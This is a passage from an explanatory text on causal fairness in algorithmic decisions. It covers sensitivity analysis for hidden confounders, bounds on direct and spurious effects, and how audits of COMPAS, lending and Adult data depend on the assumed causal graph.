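The zeros for race are not measurements. In the graph that the researchers adopted, only hidden common causes connect race with the score, so race cannot affect the score in any model they draw. All of the gap then has to be spurious, and the interval from 23.5 to 27.7 simply surrounds the observed 25.4. The paper concludes that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but this too follows from the graph. In their own analysis of COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treated prior offenses as a mediator between race and the risk class. With that arrow in the graph, part of the gap could be indirect. (Bareinboim is an author of both papers.)

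Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the graph. They also do not regard a spurious effect as harmless, because a score that picks up race through postcode, for example, can still disadvantage Black defendants. Their results for age deserve less weight because the paper gives two different widths for the spurious interval, 42 and 58 points, and the interval for the direct effect among people under 30 just includes zero.

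A 95 percent interval over models also differs from a bound because it depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities that the analyst gave the models beforehand. When many models fit the records equally well, the records cannot change their relative probabilities, so these come from the prior. Suppose one analyst of the lender's records considers every value of q and r between 0 and 1 equally likely, while a second considers only values of q between 0.2 and 0.4 and values of r between 0.4 and 0.6. Even with unlimited records, the first analyst's 95 percent interval for the effect is −0.49 to 0.29, which includes zero, and the second's is −0.28 to −0.12, which does not.

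### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from an estimate that assumes no hidden confounding and asks how badly that assumption must fail to change the conclusion. Suppose approval depends on S and on an unrecorded yes-or-no factor, such as coming from a poor family. Let

- β be the effect of S on the approval rate;
- γ be the change in the approval rate that the factor causes, equal for both groups (no interaction);
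- δ be the share of people with the factor among those with S = 1, minus the share among those with S = 0.

The observed gap is then β + γδ, so the hidden factor accounts for γδ of it. For the lender, β = −0.20 − γδ:

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = −0.2 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| γ = −0.4 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0 |
| γ = −0.6 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

In the earlier example of a lender that considers family wealth but ignores race, γ = −0.4 and δ = 0.5, so the hidden factor explains the whole gap of 0.20. The absolute values of γ and δ cannot exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.2 to explain a gap of that size. A factor that is only 10 percentage points more common in one group cannot explain this gap, however strongly it affects approval.

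The calculation gives no evidence that such a factor exists, but it lets people who know the lending business discuss how large its effect could be, instead of vaguely objecting that something may be missing. A recorded variable can serve as a benchmark. Gaebler and colleagues used the alleged offenses this way when they examined how much an omitted variable could change their estimate for prosecutors.

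### Stress tests for counterfactual fairness

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this reasoning to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They extend it to fair predictors such as Kusner and colleagues' predictor for law students. That predictor subtracts the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score due to race, then uses the two remainders. The method assumes that these remainders are unrelated. If private tutoring raises both, they are correlated, and the model may misjudge how a different race would have changed a student's record.

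The test has four steps:

1. Fit the model without hidden causes and train the fair predictor.
2. Choose a correlation p between the remainders and fit the model again.
3. Use the new model to generate the grades and exam score that each student would have had as a member of another race.
4. Give these to the predictor and average the squared changes in its predictions.

If the original model is right, the average is zero. In the law school data, it jumped as soon as p differed from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and climbed again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the climb near 1 from numerical instability, so the middle of the range is the most informative.

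They also used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization. These three features have three correlations, and an algorithm searched for the worst combination of them within a given limit. The results followed a similar pattern.

In both datasets, the fair predictor's worst score was better than the scores of ordinary predictors trained with or without race, but the scores measure different things. The fair predictor's score is how much its predictions change when a person's race changes, while an ordinary predictor's score is how far its predictions are from the fair predictor's.

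The test also leaves out hidden common causes of race and the features. If every equation were linear, correlated remainders would make no difference, because the total change that race produces in grades and exam scores would stay the same. The unfairness the test detects therefore comes from nonlinear relationships and imperfect fits.

### Bounds under limited confounding

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden common causes of S and the outcome, S and the mediators, and S and the recorded confounders. Its parameter Γ limits how much a hidden factor can change a person's odds of having a particular value of S. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 means that knowing the factor can at most double or halve the odds.

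The lender's records, which have no mediators or recorded confounders, show how such a limit works:

1. Half of the applicants have S = 1. With Γ = 2, knowing the hidden factor can put the probability that a person has S = 1 anywhere between one third and two thirds.
2. In the population where everyone has S = 1, each recorded S = 1 applicant therefore counts as at least 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 and at most 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 people. The same limits apply to S = 0.
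3. The approval rate under do(S = 1) is at least 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.
4. The approval rate under do(S = 0) is at least 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The rejection rate has the same minimum, so the approval rate is at most 0.625.
5. The effect lies between 0.225 − 0.625 = −0.40 and 0.45 − 0.375 = 0.075.

The range first reaches zero at Γ = 5/3, in the model with γ = −1 and δ = 0.2, where the hidden factor alone decides who gets a loan. Unlike the calculation with γ and δ, the analysis with Γ does not limit how strongly the factor affects approval, so even fairly weak confounding of S can explain the gap.

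For the standard fairness model, Schröder and colleagues derive sharp bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, meaning that some model within the limit reaches them. They then train a predictor to be accurate while keeping even the worst values of all three effects near zero. Because the predictor's response to its inputs is known, they only need to bound how S affects the mediators. On simulated data with hidden confounding, the average bounds over five runs were:

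| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Trained to be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0 |

The method reduced the direct effect most, although the predictor that ignored hidden confounding varied a lot from run to run.

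The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenses from a survey of US inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, and the new one predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so similar predictions do not establish that the model is fair. In the simulations, the bounds contained the true effects as long as Γ was large enough, but nobody can tell from real records how large Γ needs to be.

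### Errors in the data and in the graph

Statistical definitions of fairness need no causal graph, but they can be just as fragile. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) adapted causal sensitivity analysis to measures that compare groups using only S, the outcome and the prediction. It tested common measures with three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could greatly change the measured fairness.

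Suppose the records list 1,000 people in each of two groups as not having reoffended, and a classifier labeled 200 of them in each group high risk. The false positive rate calculated from the records is 20 percent in both groups. But suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in one group did reoffend without being caught. If the classifier labeled all 100 high risk, that group's actual false positive rate is 100 of 900, or about 11 percent. If it labeled none of them high risk, the rate is 200 of 900, or about 22 percent.

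A sensitivity analysis covers only the kind of error it varies. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) simulates 10,000 loan applicants, with sex as the sensitive attribute and direct discrimination built in. It measures harm as the share of applicants whose decision would change if sex changed only along forbidden causal paths.

| Graph that the auditor uses | Measured harm |
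|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 |
| Correct except for one extra arrow | 0.445 |
| Without the arrow from sex to the decision | 0.012 |

When the researchers added a hidden confounder to the correct graph and made it stronger, the lower end of the 95 percent interval fell to about 0.21, still far above their compliance limit of 0.05. But leaving one arrow out of the graph made the estimated discrimination almost disappear. On 1,000 real German credit records, with the forbidden arrow included, they measured a harm of 0.204, and the lower end of the interval never fell below 0.172.

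The comparison between the graphs is more useful than the absolute numbers. In another version of the simulation, Kareem and Çeliktaş report a harm of 0.386 from using age as a proxy for sex, even though they generated age and sex independently.

### Which arrows the data can orient

If the graph is unknown, a discovery algorithm can learn part of it from conditional independences. These algorithms usually assume faithfulness, and many also assume that there are no hidden common causes. Even then, several graphs can imply the same independences. For example, S → W → Y, S ← W ← Y and S ← W → Y all imply only that S and Y are independent given W, so data cannot distinguish them. An analyst who knows that no other variable in the data affects S can discard the last two, which have an arrow into S.

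A collider, a variable that two others both affect, can reveal the direction of arrows. Suppose sex and parents' income are unrelated overall but related among people with the same education. If there are no hidden common causes, the arrows must be sex → education ← parents' income. If pay depends on education and is independent of sex and parents' income once education is known, the arrow between education and pay must point to pay. If it pointed to education, education would be a collider between sex and pay, and sex and pay would be unrelated overall.

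The result is a partially directed graph, in which an edge is an arrow if it has the same direction in all the remaining graphs and a plain line otherwise. If every pair of variables is directly connected, as in the earlier loan table with S, address and approval, the data don't determine the direction of any edge.

### Training when only part of the graph is known

The cautious approach is to use only the admissible attributes and the variables that S does not affect in any of the remaining graphs. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, prove that such a predictor is fair in their sense, but note that it can lose a lot of accuracy. Their alternative lets the predictor use every feature and allows a small difference ε between the interventional distributions:

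|P(ŷ | do(s), do(a)) − P(ŷ | do(s′), do(a))| ≤ ε.

In training, they add a penalty proportional to this difference to the prediction error. A larger weight on the penalty makes the predictor fairer but less accurate. To calculate the penalty, they add the prediction to the partially directed graph, with an arrow to it from every other variable. They prove that the enlarged graph still validly summarizes the remaining graphs, so an analyst can use existing rules to check whether those graphs all give the same effect. The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

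Their "interventional fairness" is weaker than the definitions of Salimi and colleagues because it fixes only the admissible attributes and no larger sets. With no admissible attributes, it requires only a total effect of zero, so the college where one department admits only men and the other only women would pass.

The remaining graphs may disagree about the effect. In the loan table, the effect of S is −0.10 if address is a confounder and −0.28 if it is a mediator. If a lender must be fair under either graph, it has to reduce the larger of the two. In February 2026, Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a training method:

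1. The user groups related variables into clusters, such as all medical test results.
2. An algorithm learns a partially directed graph among the clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests than a graph among single variables.
3. The method lists the sets of clusters that could be the causes of S and adds others where necessary to block the remaining paths. At least one set is the right one to adjust for in the true graph.
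4. For each set, it estimates how much the distribution of predictions would differ between values of S.
5. During training, it penalizes the largest of these differences.

If the estimates are accurate, the true unfairness is at most the largest difference. This bound also requires faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no cycles among the clusters.

Chikahara compared the method with several others on three datasets. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, and the second is unfairness:

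| | Adult | German credit | Open University students |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.874; 0.030 | 0.762; 0.173 | 0.697; 0.061 |
| Penalty from a graph of single variables | 0.812; 0.015 | 0.756; 0.082 | 0.641; 0.005 |
| Worst-case penalty from a graph of clusters | 0.829; 0.014 | 0.760; 0.065 | 0.660; 0.001 |

The middle row uses the method of Zuo and colleagues. On Adult, the difference in unfairness between the last two rows is much smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage is clearer on the other two datasets. However, calculating unfairness in real data requires a graph, and Chikahara took graphs from earlier studies, so the unfairness measurements are wrong if those graphs are wrong.

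### Auditing over many graphs

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measured how much the result of an audit depends on the graph. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so nobody can check them all. Their method is a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the training data, with replacement.
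2. Run a discovery algorithm on it, subject to restrictions such as "race comes before prior convictions".
3. List every graph that fits the result, and fit a linear causal model to each.
4. Use each model to generate what every person in the test data would look like with a different S.
5. Count how often the classifier changes its prediction, and report the range over all the models.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated records with two features, using 100 resamples. For a logistic regression, the share of negative predictions that turned positive when S changed from 0 to 1 was:

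| Restriction | Average share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| S comes before both features | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from S to the first feature | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Forbidding one arrow made a large effect disappear and produced a narrow interval. A narrow interval is therefore little reassurance if the restriction is doubtful.

Valério and colleagues then trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the records of 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS dataset, without race as an input. They placed race, age and sex before the other variables and allowed no connections among those three. When they changed defendants' race from white to Black, between 27 and 42 percent of the "will not reoffend" predictions reversed, depending on the classifier. The interval for the logistic regression was 24.5 to 29.1 percent, and the other two intervals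 were less than one percentage point wide.

These results and the zero effect of race in the October 2025 paper come from much the same court records. One study examined the COMPAS score and the other new classifiers, but they also explain the association between race and prior convictions differently. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden common causes, and in their graph the association comes from these causes. The bootstrap assumes there are none, so when race is first in the causal order and has no causes in the data, the association has to come from an effect of race. The bootstrap's narrow intervals do not include uncertainty about whether hidden common causes exist.

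The study also measured how inconsistently arrows appeared, on a scale from 0 (every arrow is always present or always absent) to 1 (each appears half the time). On Adult, putting sex, race, age and native country first in the causal ordering raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67. Without the ordering, the algorithm had consistently produced some arrows that the ordering ruled out, and it produced the plausible ones less consistently. Even so, the audit result became clearer. It pointed to no discrimination, with great uncertainty, when the ordering was left out, and to classifiers that were unfair to women when it was included.

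### Three discovery procedures on one dataset

A bootstrap with one algorithm does not show what another algorithm would have found. In October 2026, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known procedures on the same variables in Adult and looked for directed paths to income:

| Procedure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Tests conditional independences; assumes no hidden common causes | An arrow from sex to income, and several paths through marital status, type of employer and working hours |
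| GES | Searches for the graph with the best statistical score; same assumption | Far fewer arrows; one from sex to income, and no directed path from race |
| FCI | Tests conditional independences; allows hidden common causes | A fully directed path from marital status only; sex, race and age unresolved |

FCI leaves more causal relations undetermined than PC and GES because it assumes less, so its result does not contradict theirs. But PC and GES should find the same partially directed graph if their assumptions hold and there are enough data. Adult is a large dataset, so their disagreement suggests that some assumption fails or that the tests and scores do not suit the data.

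An auditor who used only GES could accurately report that it found no directed path from race to income among these variables. That is a much weaker claim than saying that race does not affect income, because Adult contains no direct information on discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, and a discovery algorithm cannot find paths through unrecorded variables.

To keep such qualifications from getting lost between the analyst and the people who act on the result, Zanna and colleagues propose a form called a Causal Card. It records:

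- the decision and the exact claim about fairness;
- the graph or graphs behind the claim, and where they came from;
- the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion;
- whether the conclusion holds under other plausible graphs;
- whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved;
- what the organization decided to do as a result.

The status applies to a single claim rather than a whole graph, because one graph may give good support for one effect and little for another. The claim on the card for Adult is labelled "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no protected attribute has a fully directed path to income in all three results. According to the card, no firm statement about a discriminatory path should be based on one procedure alone.

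When a claim is unresolved but the possible harm is serious, an organization may restrict or monitor a system while it looks for better evidence. The card does not specify which graphs are plausible enough to compare, and Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors and managers would use it as intended.
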